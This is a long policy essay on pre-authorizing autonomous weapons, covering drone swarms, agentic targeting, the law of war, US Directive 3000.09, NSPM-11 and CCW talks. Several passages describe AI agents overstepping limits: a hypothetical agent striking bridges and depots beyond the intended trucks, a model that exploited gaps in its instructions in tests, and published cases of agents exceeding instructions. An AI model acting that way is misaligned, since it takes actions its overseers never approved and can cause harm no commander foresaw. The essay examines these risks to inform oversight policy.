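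Outsiders often can't determine what a person approved. The wreckage can be the same whether a drone locked on to its target before losing its link to an operator or chose the target itself. A 2021 United Nations report described Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. As Just Security recounts, some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but their Turkish manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out its strike missions.

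### A swarm with a mission

A commander might send fifty drones to destroy missile launchers and self-propelled guns in a ten-by-ten-kilometer area before dawn. Sari analyzes a similar case based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition. Normally a pilot assigns each bomb a target. In Sari's hypothetical version, the weapon searches an area for several kinds of target, ranks what it finds and divides the attack among them.

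The commander still knows the kinds of target, the area and the deadline, but she can't predict how one drone's choice will affect the next. If a drone wrongly reports that it has destroyed a launcher, the others may move on to an object that matches the profile less well. The ICRC warns that people may be able to predict the behavior of complex swarms only as probabilities. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects, and concludes that such weapons would probably be unlawful in themselves when they rely on machine learning. That conclusion seems too sweeping for a swarm in an empty desert, since commanders also predict the effects of artillery only as probabilities, though it is more convincing for a swarm over a town.

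Jamming can also defeat one of the five limits, the cap on the number of strikes. If the swarm may make ten strikes in total, the drones have to share a count of the strikes already made. Once jamming cuts the links between them, all fifty may attack because none has a record that the quota is used up. The commander could instead permit ten particular drones to strike once each. That rule works without any link, but if those ten find no targets, the other forty still can't strike.

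### An agent that assigns targets across a battlefield

Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, spanning about 400 types, and coordinates them through software called Delta, according to CSIS. People still decide on the strikes. The American company Scale AI has promoted what it calls agentic warfare, in which AI systems would plan, test and carry out multi-step actions. Just Security finds it unclear where this would fall under the Pentagon's definitions.

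A commander might give such an agent authority over her drones and order it to stop the rocket fire from the forest by nightfall. If the trucks launching the rockets are hard to find, the agent may decide to get the same result by destroying the bridge they use, the depot that fuels them or the phone mast their crews rely on. The commander had only trucks in mind, but she approved a goal instead of a target profile. The agent therefore wrote the profile itself, and she couldn't foresee even what kind of thing it would attack.

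She could add a list of permitted targets. The agent would then be more like a very large swarm, and she would know about as much in advance as the commander of the fifty drones. The list would also make the agent somewhat less useful, since she gave it a goal so that it could find means she hadn't thought of. The campaigners Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, call on states to stop using AI even to recommend targets until international rules are in place.

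### When approval of each strike comes too late

A missile that flies at 300 meters a second and appears on a ship's radar at 20 kilometers arrives in 67 seconds. One officer could approve one shot in that time, even if the crew needs part of it to confirm that the object is real. But attackers often fire several missiles together. If they fire eight, the officer has about eight seconds for each. If those missiles fly at 900 meters a second, they arrive in 22 seconds, and she has less than three seconds for each. She would also be relying on the same radar as the ship's gun, so her approvals would add very little.

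A captain who approves firing an hour before an expected attack has time to study the air traffic, warn friendly pilots, consult a lawyer and restrict the gun to the direction the attack is likely to come from. Advance approval can therefore be a better human decision than hurried approval of each shot, but only when the important facts are known early and don't change. This is usually true on an empty sea. On a forest road, the most important fact may be who is in the next vehicle, which the person giving approval may not know in advance.

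Advance approval can also reduce how many operators an army needs and how many people it kills. According to UNIAN, Ukraine hopes autonomy will help its smaller army by reducing the number of decisions each operator has to make, perhaps until one person can control many drones. And if jamming makes individual approval impossible, an army that can't pre-authorize a drone may shell the whole forest, which would probably kill more people than a drone that looks for launch rails.

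### Two hundred strikes on one approval

Suppose one approval covers 200 engagements, and the weapon misidentifies its target in 1 percent of them. On average, two strikes hit the wrong target. If a person reviews each strike before it happens and catches 90 percent of the errors, the average falls to 0.2. A reviewer who sees only information filtered by the weapon would catch far fewer.

The average also does not show the risk of a common-cause failure. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 strikes hit proper targets is about 13 percent (0.99²⁰⁰), and a mission with many wrongful strikes is unlikely. But a 1 percent chance of a fault that makes every strike wrong also gives an average of two wrongful strikes per mission. The army would then expect 99 flawless missions out of 100 and 200 wrongful strikes in the other. A reviewer is most valuable in this second case because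 she can halt the whole mission at the first error she notices. With a 90 percent chance of catching each error, she would usually stop the mission before any wrongful strike. With a single advance approval, nobody has the chance to notice an error and halt the mission unless someone is watching the results.

If the reviewer wrongly refuses 5 percent of sound requests, the army does not strike about ten legitimate targets. For planned strikes on buildings, that is a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding 1.8 wrongful strikes. But if the requests are to intercept 200 missiles heading for a ship, the ten missiles she wrongly lets through could sink it.

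### Whether a commander can take precautions in advance

The legal dispute is mainly about Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war. Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Sari notes that this duty is also customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty. The treaty's proportionality rule also forbids attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander can fulfil these duties before the weapon has found its target.

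The ICRC holds that only people can judge whether an attack is lawful. Nobody needs to intervene once the weapon is active, so the commander must make that judgment when she activates it. In the ICRC's view, she must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and the whole period. She can do this only if the weapon's use is tightly limited.

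Whether a target can safely be approved in advance depends largely on how quickly it can lose its military status. A warship will still be a lawful target in an hour. A utility truck borrowed by soldiers is a lawful target only while they use it, and a similar truck may be carrying families out of the area. A soldier can surrender or be wounded within seconds. The ICRC therefore wants to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as radars and tanks, and to rule out attacks on people. Under that rule, a truck with launch rails would probably be a permitted target, but a logging truck that resembles it would not.

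The organization also holds that advance instructions are not enough, because an attacker must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If an army could feasibly use another weapon that lets a person intervene, the law may require it to do so. Pre-authorization could therefore be lawful for the ship's gun, whose crew has no slower alternative, but unlawful for a drone hunting the truck if a piloted drone could be used instead.

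Sari thinks that the ICRC has misunderstood the duty to verify. The duty concerns the particular object under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't tell anyone whether the vehicle on the road is a launcher or an ordinary truck, and nobody can answer that question until a sensor has found the vehicle. He divides verification into four tasks:

1. Gathering information
2. Judging how reliable it is
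3. Deciding whether this kind of object is a lawful target
4. Confirming that the object found is of that kind

With the Harpy, people complete the third task before launch, and the machine does some or all of the others.

Proportionality raises the same difficulty, because nobody can estimate the harm to bystanders without knowing where the target is. Sari sees three options. The weapon can send its data back to a person, which takes time. It can assess proportionality itself, but he reports that lawyers almost universally consider this beyond current AI. Or its designers can program it to withdraw whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it much less useful.

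Sari describes what happens more accurately, since the machine does make the final check. But that check doesn't necessarily satisfy a duty that the treaty places on people. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the Australian military education site Grounded Curiosity, argues that earlier human input can't replace control while the weapon is in use. On that view, few pre-authorized weapons would be acceptable without close supervision. William Boothby, a lawyer whom Sari cites, takes nearly the opposite position. He writes that if no human could check the target in advance, the system itself must make the legal determinations, and much would then depend on how well it makes them. Governments haven't settled the question, and in November 2026 they gave their experts another two years to work on it, according to Anews.

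### What a frontier model adds

The person who approves a Harpy attack can read the list of radar signals the weapon will respond to. In *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, Moyes (2019) regards such profiles as important to operators' understanding of what a weapon can do. With a frontier model, a commander can instead give an order in ordinary language, such as "stop the vehicles that supply the launchers." The model then has to decide whether that includes a fuel tanker, a van delivering food or the car of a civilian mechanic. Giving the machine more discretion makes the approval vaguer, so two commanders who sign the same order may expect quite different strikes.

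Simple software outside the model can enforce three of the five limits with a map boundary, a clock and a counter, if the model can't alter them. It can't enforce a target profile or a stopping condition written in ordinary language, because only the model can interpret those. The commander would keep firm control over how many strikes take place, where and for how long, but not over whom they hit.

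A commander can't list every strike she doesn't want, so a vague approval is especially dangerous with a model that looks for gaps in its instructions, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in tests.

Supporters could reply that a loose order to a capable model may be safer than a precise order to a simple machine. The Harpy can't notice the clinic beside the radar, but a frontier model with a camera might notice it and hold its fire. The commander couldn't be sure that it would, however, because testing provides little evidence about rare situations. The ICRC considers it unlawful to use a weapon whose effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and compares doing so to "blind firing."

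A commander might also be unable to excuse herself by saying that the model surprised her. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) argues that published cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions have made harm from such behavior foreseeable to any organization that deploys them, even if the organization didn't predict exactly how the harm would happen. This argument is about civil liability, and a military court might reason differently. If the court applied the same test, a commander could be at fault for a wrongful strike that she could not have identified in advance.

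An army could avoid much of this vagueness by using the model only before the approval, to propose a target profile, an area and a time limit. People would check the proposal, and narrow software would follow it. The commander could then read and test what she was approving. The weapon would adapt less well if the enemy disguised its trucks, and a mistake in the proposed profile could still get past the reviewers. Requiring three officers to sign would help more here than with a plain-language mission, because each officer could test the profile against pictures of logging trucks.

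## United States policy on autonomous weapons

American policy lets a commander pre-authorize attacks by a weapon that picks its own targets. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service points out that the directive prohibits neither the development nor the use of such weapons, although news reports often describe it as a ban. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision and also ran the aircraft-identification experiments with Kahn, told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense.

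### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The Department of Defense requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment hours before the weapon finds a target.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate.

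Directive 3000.09 provides an approval process for weapons that need no operator once they are active. It is not a human-in-the-loop rule, which would require an operator to select every target. The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive's standard of human judgment means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. For example, a commander who sends a drone to hunt rocket trucks within five kilometers of a sawmill for an hour has made those decisions, so she could meet the standard without seeing any of the trucks.

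Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than this. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from NOTUS, quotes one as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't require that. The official may have been describing current practice, and Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon. But the Pentagon hasn't said that it has none, and projects such as Whiplash, which aims to produce autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually lead to one. The official promised a human in the loop only for "critical operational decisions", which might mean the decision to start a mission rather than the choice of each target.

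A flexible standard makes sense because a captain can't usefully approve each shot at a salvo of fast missiles, and requiring her to do so would protect nobody. But outsiders can hardly ever show that the Pentagon has broken such a standard. Two officers might disagree about whether a six-hour search over a district with twenty villages involves enough human judgment, and the directive sets no maximum number of hours, square kilometers or strikes that would settle the matter. In practice, the officials who review the weapon decide what level of judgment is appropriate.

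### Limits on what a weapon may do once it is active

The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from an operator. A drone can't get that input if the enemy has jammed its radio link, so it would have to break off.

This covers two of the five limits a commander can set in advance (area and time) and part of a third (the conditions for stopping). Senior officials also consider the kinds of target when they review a weapon. The directive doesn't specifically require a cap on the number of strikes, although the other "operational constraints" it mentions could include one.

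The Pentagon's directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than making them as rare as possible. It explains that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. That is sensible, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but the directive doesn't specify what rate of unintended attacks is acceptable.

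Under US policy, only weapons in the operator-supervised category must be designed so that an operator can stop an attack. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI do call for the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways, but a drone that has lost its link can't receive the command.

### Exclusions and exemptions

The directive doesn't apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities or anything that isn't a weapon system. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz said it doesn't cover early scientific and technological research either.

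Directive 3000.09's exclusion of cyber capabilities matters most for frontier models. Most of the evidence that these models exceed their instructions comes from computer security tests, and a model that attacked an enemy's power grid through its control network could cut power to hospitals. The directive would not require a review of such a model, even if it chose which substations to attack, though other laws and orders govern cyber operations.

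Semi-autonomous weapons and three groups of autonomous weapons have to follow the directive but don't need its special review by senior officials. The first two groups are supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend either people or uncrewed vehicles. The third is systems, such as jammers, that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The table applies these rules to some examples.

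| System | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a truck an operator chose | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun on a crewed ship that shoots down missiles | No, because it is a local defense against equipment |
| Supervised gun on an uncrewed boat that shoots down drones | No, because it defends a deployed uncrewed vessel |
| Jammer that selects enemy drones and cuts their radio links | No, because its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
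| Supervised gun at a base that fires at people on foot | Yes, because the exemption covers only equipment |
| Drone that searches a forest for rocket trucks | Yes |
| Sea mine | The directive does not apply |
| Frontier model that drafts target lists for an officer | The directive probably does not apply |

Most of the exempt weapons are those for which advance approval is easiest to justify, because they shoot at incoming objects and a person can stop them. All exempt weapons must still meet the standard of human judgment and go through ordinary testing and legal review.

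### One drone goes through the process

If the Army wanted to buy the drone that searches for rocket trucks by itself, the drone would count as autonomous. It wouldn't count as semi-autonomous, because a commander who selects "rocket trucks" has chosen a type of target rather than a specific target group. None of the exemptions would apply, because the drone is an offensive weapon.

Three officials must approve the drone before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify seven things, including that the design allows for appropriate human judgment, that the drone will stay within the time and area set for it, and that how it chooses targets accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The officials also need a testing plan and a preliminary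 legal review. A working group from several Pentagon offices advises them.

The Army then builds and tests the drone. The tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts, for example by bolting steel pipes to logging trucks to make the trucks look like launchers. Because the drone contains AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

The Army needs three more approvals before it can use the drone in operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman sign again, but the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. By this stage, the drone must have passed its tests and the legal review must be complete. Operators need training and a display they can readily understand, and somebody must be monitoring for changes that could cause failures. The Army needs these approvals even if it calls the drone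 a prototype, because putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding under the directive.

If the Army later wants to use the drone in a desert or add fuel tankers to its targets, it may have to repeat both reviews. The directive requires new reviews when a change to the software, mission, surroundings or targets goes beyond what the officials approved.

The process makes it difficult for a single office to field an autonomous weapon on its own. Its weakest point is the word "intended", because a weapon needs no senior review if the Army intends it to attack only targets that an operator selects, even if its software could do more, as the Altius drone's reportedly can. To prevent abuse, the directive forbids commanders to use such a weapon autonomously, or modify it to be autonomous, without approval. It also requires the Pentagon to document why each exempt weapon is exempt.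 But if changing one software setting is enough to make a weapon autonomous, compliance in wartime depends on who can change that setting.

The six signatures that Directive 3000.09 requires cover only a type of weapon. A single commander can then send the drone into the forest, and nobody has to approve the strike on a particular truck. Rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may shoot, could require more. The separation proposal would require several people to approve each lethal act.

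### The waiver for urgent need

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver. The weapon must still meet the general requirements for testing and human judgment, but the officials no longer confirm that it does. The directive doesn't define an urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last.

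Congress has added some oversight. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice comes after the decision, so a weapon could be in combat for weeks before the committees hear of it. Earlier laws require notice within 30 days of any change to the directive, and yearly reports through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed.

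A waiver is easy to justify if soldiers are dying from an attack that only a new weapon can stop. But the same urgency makes it likely that nobody has tested the weapon in the conditions where it will be used. A time limit on each waiver would let the Pentagon respond quickly without permanently skipping the review.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

Directive 3000.09 mainly covers which weapons the armed forces may have, while a separate publication, the joint targeting doctrine, covers how they choose targets. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change, and Bloomberg obtained a copy. According to NDTV, which carried Bloomberg's story, a new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move toward systems in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them. The chapter also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous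 systems".

If AI starts an action and a person only monitors it, the person can stop it but doesn't approve it beforehand. The "action" in the doctrine could be something milder than a strike, such as software sending a drone to take a closer look. The doctrine describes a possible future and doesn't order anyone to give up approvals.

The publication also warns forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and states that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. It acknowledges that AI raises moral and legal dilemmas that call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't provide them.

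The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This describes current practice, so it could be true even if military doctrine anticipates more autonomy later. On the same day, the department announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. Its chief AI officer said the network would keep human judgment at the center of every targeting decision.

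More automation could also prevent some mistakes. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might check a proposed target against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This check might reveal that a target in an old file is a school. The software would not need authority to start a strike, so the example supports using AI in targeting but not removing human approval.

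### NSPM-11 and the missing update

The memorandum NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, set a 90-day deadline of September 3 for updating Directive 3000.09. No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest version available, and it is unclear how the Pentagon plans to change it. If the Pentagon has issued an unpublished update, the law requires it to tell the defense committees.

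In the memorandum, the White House says it wants the update to reflect the rapidly changing abilities of AI and to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The update must also fit the memorandum's general policy that AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" here means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon could meet that definition if a human watched it and could stop it, even if the human approved nothing beforehand.

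The same policy requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or change it significantly, without the government's knowledge and approval. The requirement was largely a response to the dispute with Anthropic. It protects soldiers from losing a tool during a battle, but it also weakens a company's power to withdraw its model and would leave the military in control of shutting it off. OpenAI has presented the power to withdraw a model as an advantage of its cloud-only agreement.

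*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Horowitz, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer. Horowitz sees more continuity than change in the memorandum. He considers an update of the directive sensible and expected, and likes the emphasis on commanders' responsibility, but he questions whether anyone will trust this White House to apply the policy responsibly. Nguyen thinks the memorandum leaves open whether AI companies, the executive branch, the courts or Congress have the authority to set the limits.

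Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the schedule. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes his June 12 letter to Hegseth, in which he warned that hasty changes could lead to the deaths of American troops, allies and civilians. Because a host country might respond to such an accident by closing its bases or airspace to American forces, Gallego argued, an enemy has a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing one. His argument is stronger than a general appeal to caution because it is about military effectiveness, but it applies only if the update weakens testing.

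Ninety days may be enough to revise a document that the Pentagon already knew needed work. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any AI policy may be out of date within six months. The yearly reviews required by the memorandum would help keep the policy current, but they would also give every administration a regular opportunity to remove a safeguard without a vote in Congress.

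### Too few people to check

The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, and the senior officials have to confirm this in both reviews. The Government Accountability Office found that, as of April 2026, the Pentagon hadn't completed 29 of the strategy's 64 planned actions, according to UA.News' *GAO*, which relays a Defense News report. A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from the end of 2024 until August 2025.

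The Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest, KJZZ reports. By comparison, the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for a single drone program, Drone Dominance, in its 2027 budget (Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026)). The shortage doesn't prove that the senior reviews are careless, because the division doesn't conduct them. But project teams told the auditors that more access to people who know the guidelines would help them, and a reviewer can't do much with a project whose team had no help following the rules.

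Pressure to approve weapons quickly is also growing. In a memorandum on counter-drone weapons, the Pentagon told officials to treat delay as an operational risk and generally to finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Anyone who denies a request to use such a weapon must document the reason and send it to a joint task force, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The problem is that an officer has to explain every refusal but never an approval. Drones do threaten American bases, and repeating a safety review of an identical system wastes time, as the memorandum recognizes. The Pentagon could keep the deadlines and require written reasons for approvals too.

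### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to supply robotic and autonomous systems to all the armed services. He argued that war is changing faster than the institutions that support it and that the United States needs large numbers of weapons as well as good ones. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that drones have caused an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Because people still pilot most of those drones and decide on the strikes, this is stronger evidence for buying drones than for removing human approval.

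The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a November 30 memo that calls for choosing a commander by January 7, 2027, and having the command partly operating by October 1, 2027. Vincent reports that creating the command requires a statute. But according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create a combatant command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, although the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The November memo states that if Congress refuses, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has.

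The published plans do not change who must approve an autonomous weapon or a strike, but they are likely to affect human authorization indirectly. The planners are developing a purchasing process that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding, and the Army wants "autonomous fires" (autonomous artillery, missiles or similar weapons) by fiscal year 2028. If many of these weapons select their own targets, the same few senior officials will have to review each one twice. The Pentagon would then have to give the officials more help, accept delays or use the waiver more often.

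### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Congress could put some of these rules into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets defense policy. The Senate's version would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS reports. It would also write some of the directive's testing requirements into law. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. A separate clause covers nuclear weapons.

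The bill's rule on planning would cover more than the directive does. It could apply to a frontier model that drafts target lists at headquarters, which the directive probably doesn't cover. But the bill uses the directive's central phrase without explaining it, so the Pentagon would still largely decide what counts as appropriate. The Pentagon would find it harder to abandon the phrase, though, because a new directive can't repeal a statute.

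Incident reports might be more useful than the general standard. Congress has had little systematic information about how often autonomous weapons attack the wrong target, and reports that covered near misses as well as deaths would also show how often operators stop a mistaken attack. How much the reports revealed would depend on how the Pentagon defined an incident. Detailed strike logs would also help investigators. The directive requires that relevant personnel be able to audit the technology and data sources, but it doesn't specifically require a record of what the weapon detected and why it fired.

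The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 4, the day before Trump signed NSPM-11. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) describes politically charged debates about the Iran war and other subjects. It is unclear whether the House version has rules similar to the Senate's on human judgment, intervention, records or incidents. According to National Law Review, only the Senate version would authorize a new command for robotic and autonomous systems.

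The bill's future was uncertain in early December. As of November 17, the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text, Legal 500 reports, and Democrats were preparing to take control of both in January. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the defense budget to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). Lawmakers faced a government shutdown deadline of December 11 with few working days left, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators' $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*. No final text appears to have been public by early December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January, the next Congress will have to start again.

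### The case for flexibility and the case for a law

The Pentagon's case for keeping the rules flexible is partly humanitarian. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service cites, the US government argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. It also wants weapons that work when the enemy has cut communications, and officials have said that rivals could force the United States to build them. These are serious reasons against a complete ban, but not against setting a maximum search time for each kind of weapon or publishing how often the Pentagon uses the waiver.

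Gallego fears that taking humans out of the kill chain would make it easier to kill and therefore to go to war. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat behind some of the Senate provisions, told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Horowitz worries less about the coming update because he expects the armed forces to insist on weapons that work, but he still thinks Congress could make a difference by putting the human role in decisions to use force into law. Nguyen wants Congress to write the Pentagon's revised weapons rules into law after the Pentagon issues them. This would let Congress draw on the military's expertise, but it might also give permanent force to rules that Congress had little part in making.

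### Whether capability matters anywhere

None of these rules sets a limit based on how capable an AI model is. Directive 3000.09 adds requirements for weapons that contain AI, but they are the same for a small image program in a drone as for a frontier model. NSPM-11 cites the changing abilities of AI as a reason to review the directive and other guidance each year and to keep accountability up to date, but it doesn't restrict any use because a model is too capable. Instead, it directs agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". The Senate's rule on planning attacks would apply to any AI used for that task.

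The policy comes closest to a capability rule in requiring a new senior review when a weapon's software changes substantially. If the Army replaced the image program in its truck-hunting drone with a frontier model, it would probably need all the approvals again. But switching to a different small program could also require them, and the rule doesn't apply to weapons that are exempt from senior review. The Army could put a frontier model into a missile whose operator chooses each target, which would require testing and a legal review but no senior approval. Senior officials would have to approve a new radar-hunting drone twice, even if it followed handwritten rules and contained no AI.

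## International rules on autonomous weapons

American policy binds only American forces, but governments have spent more than a decade discussing international rules. Most of these talks have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on what rules specific to these weapons might contain. In November the treaty's members gave the group until 2028 to develop an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be binding.

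### How one state can block a rule

The CCW is a framework to which states add protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers. A new protocol binds only the states that ratify it, but the 128 members must first adopt it by consensus, meaning that none objects. A state that would never join a protocol can therefore prevent the others from making one under the CCW.

The 2021 Review Conference, a meeting the members hold about every five years, ended without an agreement to negotiate binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that most countries there wanted such negotiations, and that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking them. An American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct also won little support. The countries settled on ten more days of talks.

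The need for consensus also affects the wording of individual sentences. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, stated that countries "shall refrain" from making, buying or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, deleted this paragraph on September 3, 2026. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have, according to an automatic transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but didn't block the text over it.

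### What the experts agreed on

The group adopted its report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3; UNODA, 2026) on September 4, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the agreed elements define a lethal autonomous weapon system, affirm that the law of war applies to it, require control and human judgment, and list precautions and accountability measures. The elements aren't a treaty and create no new obligations.

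The December draft sets out these parts in detail, but it isn't the final text. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

That draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target parameters beforehand. The definition would therefore cover a drone that finds and attacks rocket trucks by itself, even if its commander had described the trucks in detail. It might also cover a headquarters program that assigns targets to drones, if the program and the drones work as one system.

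Hours before the adoption, the chair said the group understood its revised definition to depend on what a system can do rather than what it was designed to do, according to a United Nations transcript. Directive 3000.09 gives more weight to how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon. On the chair's reading, a drone like the Altius could count as autonomous because of what its software can do.

He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets" much as the American directive does. It covers a formation that the attackers have identified themselves, but not a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. Neither his explanation nor the directive settles whether the phrase covers the tanks that scatter before the swarm arrives.

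### Limits on advance approval

The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and recommends five measures to achieve it. States should:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own;
- ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission;
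- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The first four measures were still in the text during the final week. Human Rights Watch (2026), urging states to adopt the text, listed a chain of command; limits on scale, target, time, space and number of engagements; human control over changes to the mission; and a means of deactivation. These are the terms of a pre-authorization, and they cover four of the five limits a commander can set in advance and part of the fifth, the conditions for stopping.

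The draft's second measure covers limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A commander would set all four by letting a drone attack only rocket trucks, within five kilometers of the sawmill, for one hour and no more than twice. But the draft, like the Pentagon's directive, sets no maximum for any of these limits, so much looser ones might also satisfy it.

In 2025, the chair asked governments the more basic question of whether judgment exercised before the launch counts as control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The draft implies that it can, since a cap on autonomous attacks would be pointless if someone had to approve each one. Türkiye took the same view just before the adoption, stating for the record that the final text doesn't preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorized earlier,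 and doesn't require constant human control. Türkiye's reading doesn't bind other states, but it fits the wording of the draft. The elements therefore regulate pre-authorization without forbidding it, and the measures above don't require several people to approve a strike.

The third measure is meant to stop the machine from changing its own orders, but it works better for simple weapons than for frontier models. An engineer can check whether the software has added a fourth kind of vehicle to an order that lists three. But if a model is ordered to stop the rocket fire by nightfall and attacks a bridge to do it, it arguably hasn't changed its orders. The measure can do little unless a person lists the permitted targets.

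The draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls this prohibition essential and links it to a separate requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations objected that those were not agreed legal terms, and the chair revised the wording in the final week. The prohibition may rule out a drone with unpredictable software, but it probably permits one with a known error rate if the commander can keep the expected harm within legal limits.

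### Meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners want the law to require meaningful human control. The phrase spread through the Geneva debate after 2013 and still has no agreed definition, so governments that support the standard can disagree about whether a particular drone meets it. On a strict reading, a person must be able to intervene during the attack, so a drone that starts choosing targets after losing its radio link fails. On a looser reading, a person need only understand the weapon and be able to foresee roughly what it will hit, where and when. The same drone could then pass if a person had authorized its attack in advance within tight limits.

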